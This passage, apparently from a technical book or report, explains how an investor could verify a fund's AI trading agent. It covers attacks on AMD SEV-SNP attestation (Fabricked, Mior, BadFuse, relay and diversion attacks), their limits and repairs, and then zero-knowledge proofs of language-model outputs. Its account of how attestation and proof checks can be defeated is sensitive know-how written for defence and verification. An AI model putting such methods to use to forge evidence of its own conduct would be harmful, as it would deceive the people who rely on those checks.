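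Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 processor, from AMD's newest generation, on their own motherboard. They didn't try a rented server, because cloud companies restrict changes to the start-up firmware and a mistake could have disabled the machine. The attack is "software-only" only in the sense that the attacker never opens the case. It still requires powers that a cloud company has and its customers usually don't.

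The researchers reported the Fabricked attack to AMD in August 2025. AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned to list it publicly as CVE-2025-54510. The attack became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers propose that the secure processor lock the routes itself and then rebuild its map of the memory. They also want the hardware to apply the memory rules first, but could not determine whether this would require a new generation of chips.

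*Mior* (2026) describes another attack on the same network. The attack diverts the secure processor's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, although the critical protections in main memory remain uninitialised. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Mior became public in November 2026 and, like Fabricked, requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports that the researchers demonstrated it in laboratory tests. The project's website lists Mior alongside three other attacks, including Fabricked, so the weakness seems to be in how the secure processor relies on the network rather than in a single missing check.

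### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Even if the chip is perfect, the investor still has to be connected to it. In the earlier example, the enclave tied its report to her session by including $H(n \,\|\, pk)$ in it. Designs that tie a report to a connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, are called attested TLS.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a 2026 analysis of these designs. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Register, says that the researchers tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection. None prevented relay attacks, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious machine. The article names two affected products, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and cites a high-severity vulnerability,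 CVE-2026-33697.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a fix, distinguishes relay attacks from diversion attacks. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the client's connection to a machine other than the intended one. If that machine is also genuine and runs the right program, its report passes, because a report identifies the software but not its physical location. In a relay attack, the attacker opens one session with the genuine enclave and another with the client. The attacker takes the information that binds the report to the first session, reuses it in the second, and can then read both.

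A design's resistance to relaying depends on what $d$ contains. *TEE Anchor* calls a binding weak if $d$ contains only a nonce, since the attacker can pass the client's nonce along. Robust bindings also include something specific to the session, such as the server's certificate. The attacker would then need a secret from inside the enclave, which *TEE Anchor* argues only a physical attack could leak, under its assumptions. This conclusion is more hopeful than the finding that all seven bindings failed. The two analyses may make different assumptions about what the attacker has already stolen. After TEE.fail, it is reasonable to assume that some attackers will have stolen a key.

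One proposed repair binds the report to a value that the server creates afresh for every connection. In current TLS, the server picks a secret number $y$ and sends $Y = g^y$, from which both sides work out their encryption keys. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system called TLSLatch, which puts this hash into the evidence:

$$b = H(\mathrm{Encode}(\text{server-role tag},\ \text{group},\ Y))$$

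The group is the mathematical setting the two sides agreed on for the exchange. The client computes the same hash from the $Y$ in her own connection and compares the two. Evidence for a different connection contains a different $Y$, so the comparison fails. This works only if the enclave does not attest a $Y$ supplied by an outsider. TLSLatch attests only values that belong to an active connection on its own machine, and it requires no change to the application.

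This repairs $d$ but not $k$. Someone with a stolen attestation key can still sign a report with the correct $b$ for a connection to an ordinary computer. *TEE Anchor* therefore adds an endorsement that shows which organisation the machine belongs to, so that a client can refuse machines outside a trusted organisation's control. The Internet Engineering Task Force's SEAT working group is including formal verification, the mathematical checking of a protocol, in its standards for attested connections.

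### Physical attacks and the party under suspicion

Intel and AMD openly exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise their enclaves will resist. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to another group of researchers, refers readers to a table in the technical paper on SEV-SNP that states the exclusion.

There is a good case for accepting weaker protection against physical attacks. A large data centre has guards, cameras and rules about who may open a server. Many of the people who might attack a virtual machine there never touch the hardware. They might be a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor or an administrator who works from another city. Stronger memory protection can also limit how much memory is covered. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly but covered only 512 megabytes, and that Intel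 moved to deterministic encryption on servers so that it could cover a terabyte. The present design is very useful to a company that trusts its cloud provider's building but not every employee and program in it.

*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a set of AMD slides (Powell, 2022), titles its threat model "Untrusted Cloud Provider" and assumes that the provider may run malicious hypervisors, misconfigure the platform and install malicious devices. Such a provider could presumably also reach the memory sockets on the same board. The exclusion of physical attacks on memory therefore seems to reflect what the chip can withstand more than what a dishonest provider could do. De Meulemeester and colleagues list some of the people who might get the brief access that DDRop needs: technicians, contractors, someone in the supply chain before the server arrives, or officials with a legal order.

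Whether the exclusion matters to the investor depends on where the server is. If the fund owns it and keeps it in its own office, the threat model leaves out the party she has most reason to suspect. The fund has all the time it needs with the machine, and a trading strategy is worth far more than a $159 device. The report would still be some evidence that no outside hacker interfered, but it would be little better than the fund's own word that the fund itself did not. The same would be true of a state that hosts its own machines under an AI treaty.

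She is much better off if the fund rents the server from a large cloud company. The fund then cannot fit an interposer and normally cannot replace the start-up firmware, so it cannot carry out TEE.fail, DDRop, Fabricked or Mior on that machine. But she has to know that the machine is really in the cloud company's building, because the fund could produce the same kind of report with a genuine chip in its own office, or with a key extracted from one.

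Many blockchain projects let anyone with a trusted attestation report join, wherever their machine is. Chuang and colleagues found that such projects began moving towards location checks after their disclosure. A stricter option is to accept only listed processors in buildings known to be secure. The investor could ask the cloud company for the identity of the fund's processor and reject reports from any other, including those signed with a key from a second-hand server.

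This arrangement is reasonable, but it requires her to trust the cloud company as well as the hardware. The company must guard the server, keep an honest list of its processors and not help the fund. That may be easy to accept when the company has thousands of customers and little to gain from one fund's trades. It doesn't help a relying party who suspects the cloud company, and that suspicion is the usual reason for buying confidential computing.

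### What patches and revocation can undo

Manufacturers do repair flaws they consider within scope. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let a host redirect programs inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD released updates in July and October 2025, before researchers published the details in January 2026. An investor who insisted on recent firmware would have benefited from the fix without knowing about the flaw. But patches can be incomplete. *SKYFALL*, an attack that reads protected data from AMD virtual machines, exploits gaps in the fixes for older attacks.

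Recovery after a patch depends on the keys. With AMD's older technology, each chip had one permanent signing key. An attacker could install flawed old firmware, extract the key and go on forging reports for every later version, and no update would help. SEV-SNP's separate key for each firmware version is meant to prevent this. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed $s_{255}$ and applies a hash function repeatedly:

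$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware of version $v$ receives the seed $s_v$ and derives its signing key from it. Version 10 can compute the seeds for version 9 and below, but it cannot run the hash backwards to get the seed for version 11. So if attackers steal a key through flawed firmware, AMD can release a new version, and the investor can refuse the old one.

All of this relies on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using only software from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack, BadFuse, requires full control of the host and its stored firmware. AMD had blocked software from reading the part of the chip that holds the seed but had not properly blocked writes to it. Anyone who has a chip's root seed can compute every $s_v$ and sign a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD has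 not yet released, so the investor's demand for recent firmware gives no protection on that chip.

In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD thanks Shen for reporting a way to run unauthorised code on the secure processor. The notice doesn't mention BadFuse by name. It describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD supplied patches anyway as an extra layer of defence. On the Milan generation, however, the patch left the boot loader's security version unchanged, so a relying party who checks only that number cannot tell a patched machine from an unpatched one.

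The other remedy is revocation. The manufacturer publishes a list of certificates that are no longer valid, and the investor's computer rejects reports that depend on them. This helps more against some attacks than others.

| Attack | Would revoking a key help? | Would new firmware help? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Yes, but the same device could extract a replacement key | No, it cannot change the memory encryption |
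| BadFuse | Only if it covers the chip under every firmware version | Not once somebody has the root seed |
| Fabricked | No, the attacker never has the key | Yes, if the secure processor locks and rechecks the routes |
| DDRop | No, the attacker never has the key | No simple software patch exists |
| Relay under a weak binding | No, the attacker never has the key | No, the connection protocol has to change |

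If an attacker does have a key, someone must first find out which key it is. Extraction may leave no trace on the machine, and a signature made elsewhere with a stolen key verifies just as the chip's own would. Flawed proof systems can also fail without any visible sign. The fund's mandate could be broken every day of the quarter while every check on her screen succeeds.

Once the manufacturer revokes the key, an attacker can no longer use it to fool a relying party that checks for revocation. But revocation can't make a leaked secret private again. If the fund's cloud company has read the trading strategy, it still has that information. The same is true of passwords and model weights that a key broker released to a false enclave, although the fund can at least change the passwords, which it can't do with the strategy.

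Revocation also cannot separate true old reports from false ones. If the investor kept every report and recorded when it arrived, nobody can insert a new forgery into last month's records. But to use those dates she would need to know when the theft took place, and an attack's publication date shows only that the attack was possible by then. Suppose her fund's agent ran on a vulnerable AMD server in the last quarter of 2025, after Schlüter and colleagues had reported Fabricked to AMD but before they published it. She may be able to learn from the firmware version in her old reports that the server was vulnerable, but not whether anyone attacked it.

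## What a proof of computation shows

With a mathematical proof, the investor would not need to know whether anyone had attacked the server, because the proof's validity does not depend on the machine that produced it. The fund could run the computation on a server with an interposer in every memory socket, and a false answer would still fail her check. But somebody has to translate the agreed program into equations, and the fund has to do far more computing than running the program requires.

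### The statement

Each proof concerns one exact statement. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on proving the output of language models, uses a statement of the form

$$y = F(W, x, s)$$

where $W$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the reply and $s$ for a seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The investor holds a commitment to $W$ and doesn't need the weights themselves. In words, the statement is "for the committed program and weights, this input gives this output". $F$ has to fix every rounding step, since an answer that is off by one in its last digit counts as false. The seed should come from outside the fund, which could otherwise try new seeds until it got the trade it wanted.

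The mandate check has the same form. $F$ is a program that compares positions with limits, the hidden input is the list of positions behind the fund's commitment, and $y$ is the answer "within limits".

### Completeness, soundness, succinctness and zero-knowledge

The prover, here the fund, produces the proof, and the verifier, here the investor's computer, checks it. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, defines completeness and soundness as probabilities over the verifier's random choices. Let $f$ be the agreed computation. A system is complete if an honest prover $P$ can convince the verifier $V$ of the correct answer $y = f(x)$:

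$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ from } P] \ge 1 - \delta_c$$

The completeness error $\delta_c$ is zero in most systems, so an honest fund never fails the check through bad luck. A system is sound if no cheating prover $P^*$ can convince the verifier of a wrong answer $y \ne f(x)$, except with a small probability $\delta_s$:

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ from } P^*] \le \delta_s$$

The textbook definition requires only an error of at most 1/3, because the verifier can reduce it by repeating the check. If honest provers never fail, the verifier can accept only if all $k$ repetitions succeed, which lowers the error from $\delta_s$ to $\delta_s^k$. Practical systems are designed for errors around $2^{-128}$.

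In some systems this bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. More often it holds only against provers who cannot break the cryptography the system uses, such as a hash function. Specialists call the second kind of system an argument instead of a proof, but most people call its output a proof.

Ordinary soundness is too weak for the mandate check because it guarantees only that the proved statement is true. The fund's commitment is a short hash, and there are vastly more possible lists of positions and random numbers than there are hashes. Some list that obeys the limits therefore almost certainly fits the commitment, whatever the fund holds, although nobody could find that list in practice. Proving that such a list exists doesn't show that the fund's actual holdings comply. The investor needs a stronger property called knowledge soundness, under which a prover can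 convince her only by knowing a compliant list that fits the commitment.

Succinctness concerns the size of the proof $\pi$ compared with the witness $w$, the private data behind the statement. Thaler calls a system succinct if

$$|\pi| = o(|w|)$$

which means that the proof shrinks to a negligible fraction of the witness as the witness grows. Many other authors require much shorter proofs than that. Even a succinct proof can be large, and Solberg's proofs for language models take up more than 100 megabytes. Users generally want the check to be fast as well, because someone who already has all the data could otherwise just rerun the program.

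A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. To make this exact, cryptographers ask whether she could have produced everything she saw by herself. There must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that never sees the witness and still satisfies

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x, y) \approx \mathrm{View}_V(P, x, y)$$

The right-hand side is everything the verifier sees when interacting with an honest prover, and $\approx$ means that nobody can feasibly distinguish the two sides.

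Thaler gives an example with a very long list of $N$ numbers. The prover claims that every number from 1 to $N$ appears in it, and both sides know that half of them are missing if the claim is false. The verifier names a random number, the prover replies with its position, and she looks there. She catches a false claim half of the time. If the claim is true, she learns only which number is at one random position, which she could have found out by picking a random position herself. The simulator picks a random position, reads the number there, and records that number as the verifier's question. A cheating prover can't do this, because the verifier chooses the number before he gives a position. The protocol is zero-knowledge only if the verifier chooses at random, because she could otherwise ask for a particular number and learn its position.

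A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Sable's proofs reveal some values from the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve, a system that Anthropic developed at the same time, hides the weights. The fund would also need zero-knowledge proofs to hide its positions.

### Checking a product without repeating it

The investor could catch every false answer by redoing the computation, but she can often do so with much less work. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test for matrix multiplication, an operation that language models perform constantly. Suppose the fund multiplies

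$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The true product is

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

but the fund claims that it is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The investor picks a random vector $r$, say $(1,1)$. She multiplies $B$ by $r$ to get $(11, 15)$, multiplies $A$ by that result, and compares it with $C$ times $r$:

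$$A(Br) = \begin{pmatrix}41\\93\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Cr = \begin{pmatrix}41\\94\end{pmatrix}$$

The second entries differ, so the claim is false. She never computed $AB$.

Only the bottom right entry of $C$ is wrong, so the test misses the error exactly when the second entry of $r$ is zero. Freivalds' original version drew the entries of $r$ only from zeros and ones, as *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) notes, and would miss this error half the time. Modern versions work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ with arithmetic that wraps around at the prime $p$. If the entries of $r$ are random elements of the field, the test misses the error with probability $1/p$. According to *Maverick* (2026), the test misses any wrong product with probability at most $1/p$.

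The fund must not know $r$ in advance. If it had expected $(1,1)$, it could have claimed 42 and 51 in the bottom row, which sum to 93 just as 43 and 50 do. It must therefore fix its answer before the investor draws $r$. It must also use the same answer afterwards. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) freezes the claimed product before the test, so no later step can use a matrix other than the one that passed.

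The standard method of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the test takes three matrix–vector products, or $3n^2$. With $n = 4{,}096$, the test takes about 50 million multiplications instead of about 69 billion. But *Maverick* finds that for the product of a matrix and a single vector, the test takes as much computation as redoing the work. This matters for language models, which multiply their weights by one new vector at a time when they write a reply for a single user. The prover can get around this by waiting until the reply is finished and treating all the vectors together as a matrix.

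The investor can't use Freivalds' test directly on the fund, because she would need to see all three matrices and the test covers only multiplication. But the full systems rely on the same method. The prover commits to an answer, and the verifier then checks it at a random place, where a false answer is very likely to fail.

### From a program to equations

To prove something about a whole program, the prover first runs it and records the processor's state after every step. This machine trace is far more detailed than an agent's execution trace, because a single model reply takes billions of arithmetic operations. The trace serves as the witness, and the prover must show the verifier that it follows the processor's rules.

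Thaler explains a way to express those rules that records only the few values each step uses. One set of equations checks that each state follows from the one before. Another uses a copy of the trace, sorted by memory address and then by time, to check that each read returns the value last written to that address. The total size is then close to the number of steps. Describing the whole memory after every step would take far more space. A program with a million steps and a million memory cells would need at least a trillion values, nearly all of them copies.

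The equations, or constraints, contain only addition and multiplication in a finite field, so other operations have to be expressed in terms of these two. For a division by $b$, the prover supplies a number $e$, and the constraint $e \cdot b = 1$ confirms that $e$ is the inverse of $b$. This is much shorter than encoding a method for finding $e$.

Suppose the mandate lets the fund hold at most 127 shares of a company, and let $q$ be its position. To show that $127 - q$ isn't negative, the prover writes it with seven binary digits:

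$$127 - q = b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \dots + 64b_6, \qquad b_i(b_i - 1) = 0$$

The constraint on the right forces each $b_i$ to be 0 or 1, so the sum must lie between 0 and 127. If the fund holds 130 shares, $127 - q$ is $-3$, which in the field is $p - 3$. That number is too large for seven binary digits, so the fund cannot satisfy the constraints.

A dishonest prover can also exploit wraparound. With $p = 101$, a position of 151 shares is the same field element as a position of 50. Solberg uses a prime close to $2^{31}$ because small numbers make the prover faster, but an ordinary calculation in a language model, such as the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers, can reach $2^{29}$. Solberg therefore gives every constraint explicit bounds and proves that, within those bounds, the constraint holds in the field exactly when it holds for ordinary integers.

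The prover then has an enormous table of values, and a single wrong entry might make the answer false. Checking a few random entries would almost certainly miss it. Turning the table into a polynomial solves this problem, because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. Thaler illustrates this with the lists $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 0)$, whose entries become the coefficients of $2 + x + x^2$ and $2 + x$. The lists differ in only one of three entries, but modulo 11 the polynomials differ everywhere except at $x = 0$, so a random point reveals the difference with probability 10/11. In a field with $2^{128}$ elements, one random point is practically certain to reveal it.

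### The sum-check protocol

The prover now has to show that every constraint holds, meaning that every error term is zero. The verifier gives each error a random weight, and the prover shows that the weighted sum is zero. Without the weights, an error of 1 could cancel an error of $-1$. The sum may have billions of terms, but the sum-check protocol reduces it to one calculation at a random point.

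Thaler works through a small case with the polynomial

$$g(X_1, X_2, X_3) = 2X_1^3 + X_1X_3 + X_2X_3$$

Its values at the eight points where every variable is 0 or 1 add up to 12. To prove this, an honest prover leaves $X_1$ open, adds up $g$ over the other two variables and sends the result:

$$s_1(X_1) = 8X_1^3 + 2X_1 + 1$$

The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 1 + 11 = 12$. She then picks a random number, say 2, and calculates $s_1(2) = 69$. The prover must now show that the values of $g(2, X_2, X_3)$ add up to 69, which is a sum with half as many terms. He sends $34 + X_2$, and she checks that $34 + 35 = 69$. She picks 3, which gives 37. He sends $16 + 5X_3$, and she checks that $16 + 21 = 37$. She picks 6, which gives 46. No variables are left, so she calculates $g(2, 3, 6)$ herself and also gets 46.

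Suppose the prover claims that the total is 15. The values of his first polynomial at 0 and 1 have to add up to 15, so he can't send the true one. He might send $8X_1^3 + X_1 + 3$, which agrees with the true polynomial only at $X_1 = 2$. If the verifier happens to pick 2, he can answer honestly from then on and she will accept the lie. If she picks anything else, he has to defend another false sum with one fewer variable, and eventually she compares his answer with a value of $g$ that she works out herself.

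In general, two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. With $v$ variables there are $v$ rounds, so the soundness error is at most

$$\frac{vd}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field. A sum with $2^{36}$ terms, as many as there are multiplications in the product of two 4,096-square matrices, takes only 36 rounds. The prover still has to do work in proportion to the whole sum.

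### Committing to the weights and the trace

At the end of the protocol, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial at one random point. In the fund's case, the polynomial depends on the positions, the weights and the machine trace, none of which she has, so she has to get the value from the fund. The fund must commit to these data before she asks anything, so that it can't make up a value to suit her question.

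Many systems use a Merkle tree for this. The fund hashes the entries of a table in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. To reveal one entry later, it sends that entry with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the investor recomputes the path up to the root. For a table with a billion entries, she needs about thirty hashes. The fund can't reveal two different values for the same entry unless it finds two inputs with the same hash.

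A Merkle tree fixes the entries but doesn't guarantee that they come from a polynomial of low degree. A polynomial commitment adds that guarantee. In one simple design, the fund commits to the polynomial's values at every point of the field, and the investor tests at random places whether the values are consistent with a low-degree polynomial. Thaler describes this design as impractical because the prover takes too long, but faster systems use the same idea. Sable uses one of them, with a Merkle root as its commitment to the weights.

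Anyone can recompute that root from an open model's published weights. With a closed model, the investor can tell that two proofs used the same weights, but not which model the weights belong to. She has to trust the model company to publish the commitment and say truthfully what it covers.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the investor has had to ask the questions herself, and a transcript of the conversation wouldn't convince anybody else, because she and the fund could have made it up together. The Fiat–Shamir method solves this by deriving each question from a hash of the statement and everything the prover has sent so far:

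$$r_i = H(\text{statement}, g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the prover's message in round $i$. The fund computes every question itself and sends the complete transcript as one file, which anyone can check by recomputing the hashes. The verifier no longer picks the questions, so she can't use them to extract information.

Each question has to depend on the message before it. In the example above, a prover who knew the first question would be 2 could send $8X_1^3 + X_1 + 3$ and have a false total of 15 accepted. Under Fiat–Shamir, changing the message changes the question. The hash also has to include the statement, or a dishonest prover could complete most of the proof first and then choose an input that fits the proof.

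A dishonest fund can still try millions of different messages in private until the hash produces a question that suits it. An interactive verifier would notice repeated failures. According to Thaler, someone who makes one attempt per second against an interactive system with an error of $2^{-60}$ would need more than 30 years to make $2^{30}$ attempts, and would still have only about a one in a billion chance of success. Against the Fiat–Shamir version, the cheat needs about $2^{60}$ hashes and no contact with the verifier. In 2020, nearly $2^{64}$ evaluations of an older hash function cost $45,000. Thaler says the usual recommendation for non-interactive systems is therefore at least 100 or 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take at least $2^{100}$ or $2^{128}$ steps. Sable's error of $2^{-103}$, which includes 30 bits from extra hashing that the system requires of the prover,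 is near the lower end of that range.

### What a zkVM adds

Engineers can write constraints by hand for each program, but this is slow. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) avoids most of this work because its designers write constraints only once, for a simple processor. Programmers can then compile ordinary code for that processor, and the zkVM runs the code, records the machine trace and proves that every step followed the processor's rules.

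Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, divide a zkVM into five algorithms. The first sets up the public parameters, and the second computes a commitment $C_P$ to the program. The third translates the program into constraint templates, which the fourth fills with the trace in order to produce a proof $\pi$. The last one is the investor's check:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, C_P, x_{\mathrm{pub}}, y, \pi) \in \{0, 1\}$$

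where $vk$ is a public verification key and $x_{\mathrm{pub}}$ is the public input. For the mandate check, the public input would contain the commitment to the positions and the hash of the mandate's fourth edition. The positions and the random number used in the commitment would be private inputs. The program would recompute the commitment from them, compare every position with the limits and return $y$.

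$C_P$ identifies the program in a proof, as the measurement does in an attestation report, so the investor still needs a reproducible build and someone who has read the source. Lin and colleagues use $C_P$ as the agent's identity. Before two agents do business, each can demand a proof that the other is running its registered program. A stolen password or signing key would not be enough to produce that proof.

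A zkVM has to prove the processor's bookkeeping for each instruction as well as the useful arithmetic. This overhead is tolerable for a short program that checks limits, but for an entire language model, Sable uses constraints designed for the model's operations.

### From interactive proofs to working systems

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and Babai introduced a closely related form the same year. A year later, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau added arguments, which rely on cryptography. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed the sum-check protocol, which Shamir used to show that some problems that seem to need exponential time have interactive proofs that an ordinary computer can check.

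A verifier can check a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols. But a PCP can be very long, and sending all of it would undo the savings from reading so little. Kilian showed in 1992 that the prover can commit to the PCP and reveal only the symbols the verifier asks for.

These results were theoretical. Thaler writes that a naive implementation would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published the GKR protocol, which applies sum-check to a calculation layer by layer, and later researchers made it fast enough to use. Another approach avoided short PCPs altogether. In his lecture slides *Modern Verifiable Computation*, Thaler traces it to papers from 2007 and 2013 and says that every argument system implemented by then was based on it. Public blockchains later created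 a demand for proofs of fairly simple statements, which the new systems could produce with acceptable overhead.

### What soundness depends on

The mathematics guarantees soundness only under certain assumptions, and an attacker needs just one of them to be false.

- The cryptography is hard to break. A fund that could find two inputs with the same hash could change its data after committing to it. Some systems rely on the discrete logarithm problem instead of hashes, and a large quantum computer could solve that problem.
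- The setup was honest, in systems that need one. KZG, a common polynomial commitment, uses public parameters that somebody has to compute from a secret number. Anyone who keeps the number can prove false statements. Developers therefore usually hold a ceremony in which many people each contribute a part of the secret and destroy it, so that one honest participant is enough. Sable needs no such ceremony.
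- The prover could not predict or choose the questions. With Fiat–Shamir, this means that the hash function has to behave like a random one and has to cover the whole statement. Security proofs usually take the random behaviour for granted, which is called the random-oracle model.
- The constraints describe the right program. If a programmer forgot the constraint $b_0(b_0 - 1) = 0$ in the position check, a fund with 130 shares could set $b_0$ to $-3$ and the other digits to zero, and the check would pass.
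- The verifier software is correct and does every check in the protocol.

Engineers have accidentally broken several of these assumptions in working systems. Formal verification can reduce the risk. Solberg reports that Anthropic proved the soundness of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but only tested the programs that implement it. A machine-checked theorem also applies only to the exact protocol it describes. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on an existing formal version of sum-check, but treats the textbook version separately because the two limit the degree of the prover's polynomials differently.

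With a proof, the investor doesn't have to trust the chip, its firmware or the machine at the other end of her connection, as she would with attestation. There is no secret that someone could steal and use to forge a proof of a false result, except the setup secret in systems such as KZG. A nonce in the public input stops the fund from reusing an old proof. Other people can check the same proof years later without the weights or any help from the fund or a vendor, if the cryptography is still secure.

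She still needs to know that the committed program is the one she agreed to, that it checks the right things, and that someone other than the fund ran the verifier. The proof also doesn't show whether a price was genuine before the program read it. The machine that computes the proof has to read the positions, so the fund still has reason to care who controls that machine.

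## Proving a language model's output and a whole agent run

The mandate check is a short program. If the fund also wants to prove that a particular language model chose the trades, the agreed program is the model itself, which has billions of weights and runs a separate round of calculation for every word it writes. For years researchers could prove the output of only very small models. In 2026 they began to do so for models that companies use, although each proof still takes dozens of times more computing than generating the answer.

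### What makes a transformer expensive to prove

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token takes in information from other tokens, and an MLP step, which transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and runs again. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

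Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A forward pass of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications, according to Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*. A model with 32 billion weights needs over 100 trillion to read 4,096 tokens. Fortunately, the prover doesn't have to prove them one by one. To check a product $C = AB$, the verifier picks a random point $(r, s)$, and the claim about the whole product becomes a claim about one sum:

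$$\tilde{C}(r, s) = \sum_k \tilde{A}(r, k)\,\tilde{B}(k, s)$$

The tilde marks the polynomial that the prover builds from a matrix's entries. If the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, this sum has 4,096 terms, and the sum-check protocol finishes in 12 rounds. The prover has to compute $C$, as any server would, but its work beyond that grows only with the number of entries in the matrices.

The intermediate values are a heavier burden, because the prover has to account for every number the model calculates on the way to its answer and commit to a large share of them. In Solberg's Sable, the proof for 16,384 tokens and a 32-billion-weight model contains about 640 billion committed numbers. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.5 terabytes, but the GPU has only 96 gigabytes of memory. Sable therefore works through one layer at a time and recalculates what it cannot store.

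GPUs also speed up proving less than one might expect, because their fastest circuits multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems work with field elements of 31 to 256 bits. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviewed twenty hardware designs for faster proving and found that only three had results for any machine-learning model.

Some steps of a transformer are not made of additions and multiplications at all. Attention uses the softmax function, which turns scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into weights that add up to 1:

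$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

The prover can express the sum and the division as constraints, but an exponential has no simple form in a finite field. Most systems therefore list all the allowed inputs in a table, each with its correct output, and prove that every pair the model used appears in the table. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 entries. A common way to prove this is LogUp, which packs each pair into a single number and checks the equation

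$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X - u_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X - t_j}$$

at a random $X$. Here the $u_i$ are the packed pairs that the model used, the $t_j$ are the entries of the table, and $m_j$ is the number of times the model used entry $j$. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match.

However, in a field with $p$ elements, $p$ copies of the same term add up to zero, so a dishonest prover could use the same wrong pair exactly $p$ times and the equation would still hold. This attack needs at least $p$ lookups. Sable's $p$ is about two billion, and its proof for 16,384 tokens makes 720 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits them into 726 groups, each too small to contain $p$ copies of the same pair.

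### Turning floating-point arithmetic into integers

A proof needs a function with exactly one right answer. Companies normally run language models with floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the software changes or when more users' requests arrive together. The model's scores for possible next tokens then differ slightly, and if this changes one token, all later tokens may change too.

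Most provers avoid this by quantising the model, which here means replacing it with a different model that uses only integers and fixes every rounding step. On a standard test text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original gave the highest score to the same token at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Solberg had better results with the newer Qwen3 models, whose integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two common tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A model can evidently lose little ability from quantising, even if it often words its answers differently.

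A provider could serve the integer model itself. Solberg built software that does this. It processed a 4,096-token prompt and generated 16 tokens in 1.86 seconds, while a standard server using 8-bit floating-point numbers took a little over one second for almost the same work.

Sampling turns out to be easy. Suppose the model has converted its scores into integer weights with running totals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ and a grand total $S$, and that $C_0 = 0$. The seed determines a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the model must pick the token $k$ for which

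$$C_{k-1} \le uS < C_k$$

The proof only has to check these comparisons. In Sable, random sampling added 304 lookups to more than 100 billion and did not measurably change the proving time. Sable derives the seed from a nonce that the client supplies, so the fund does not control the seed.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

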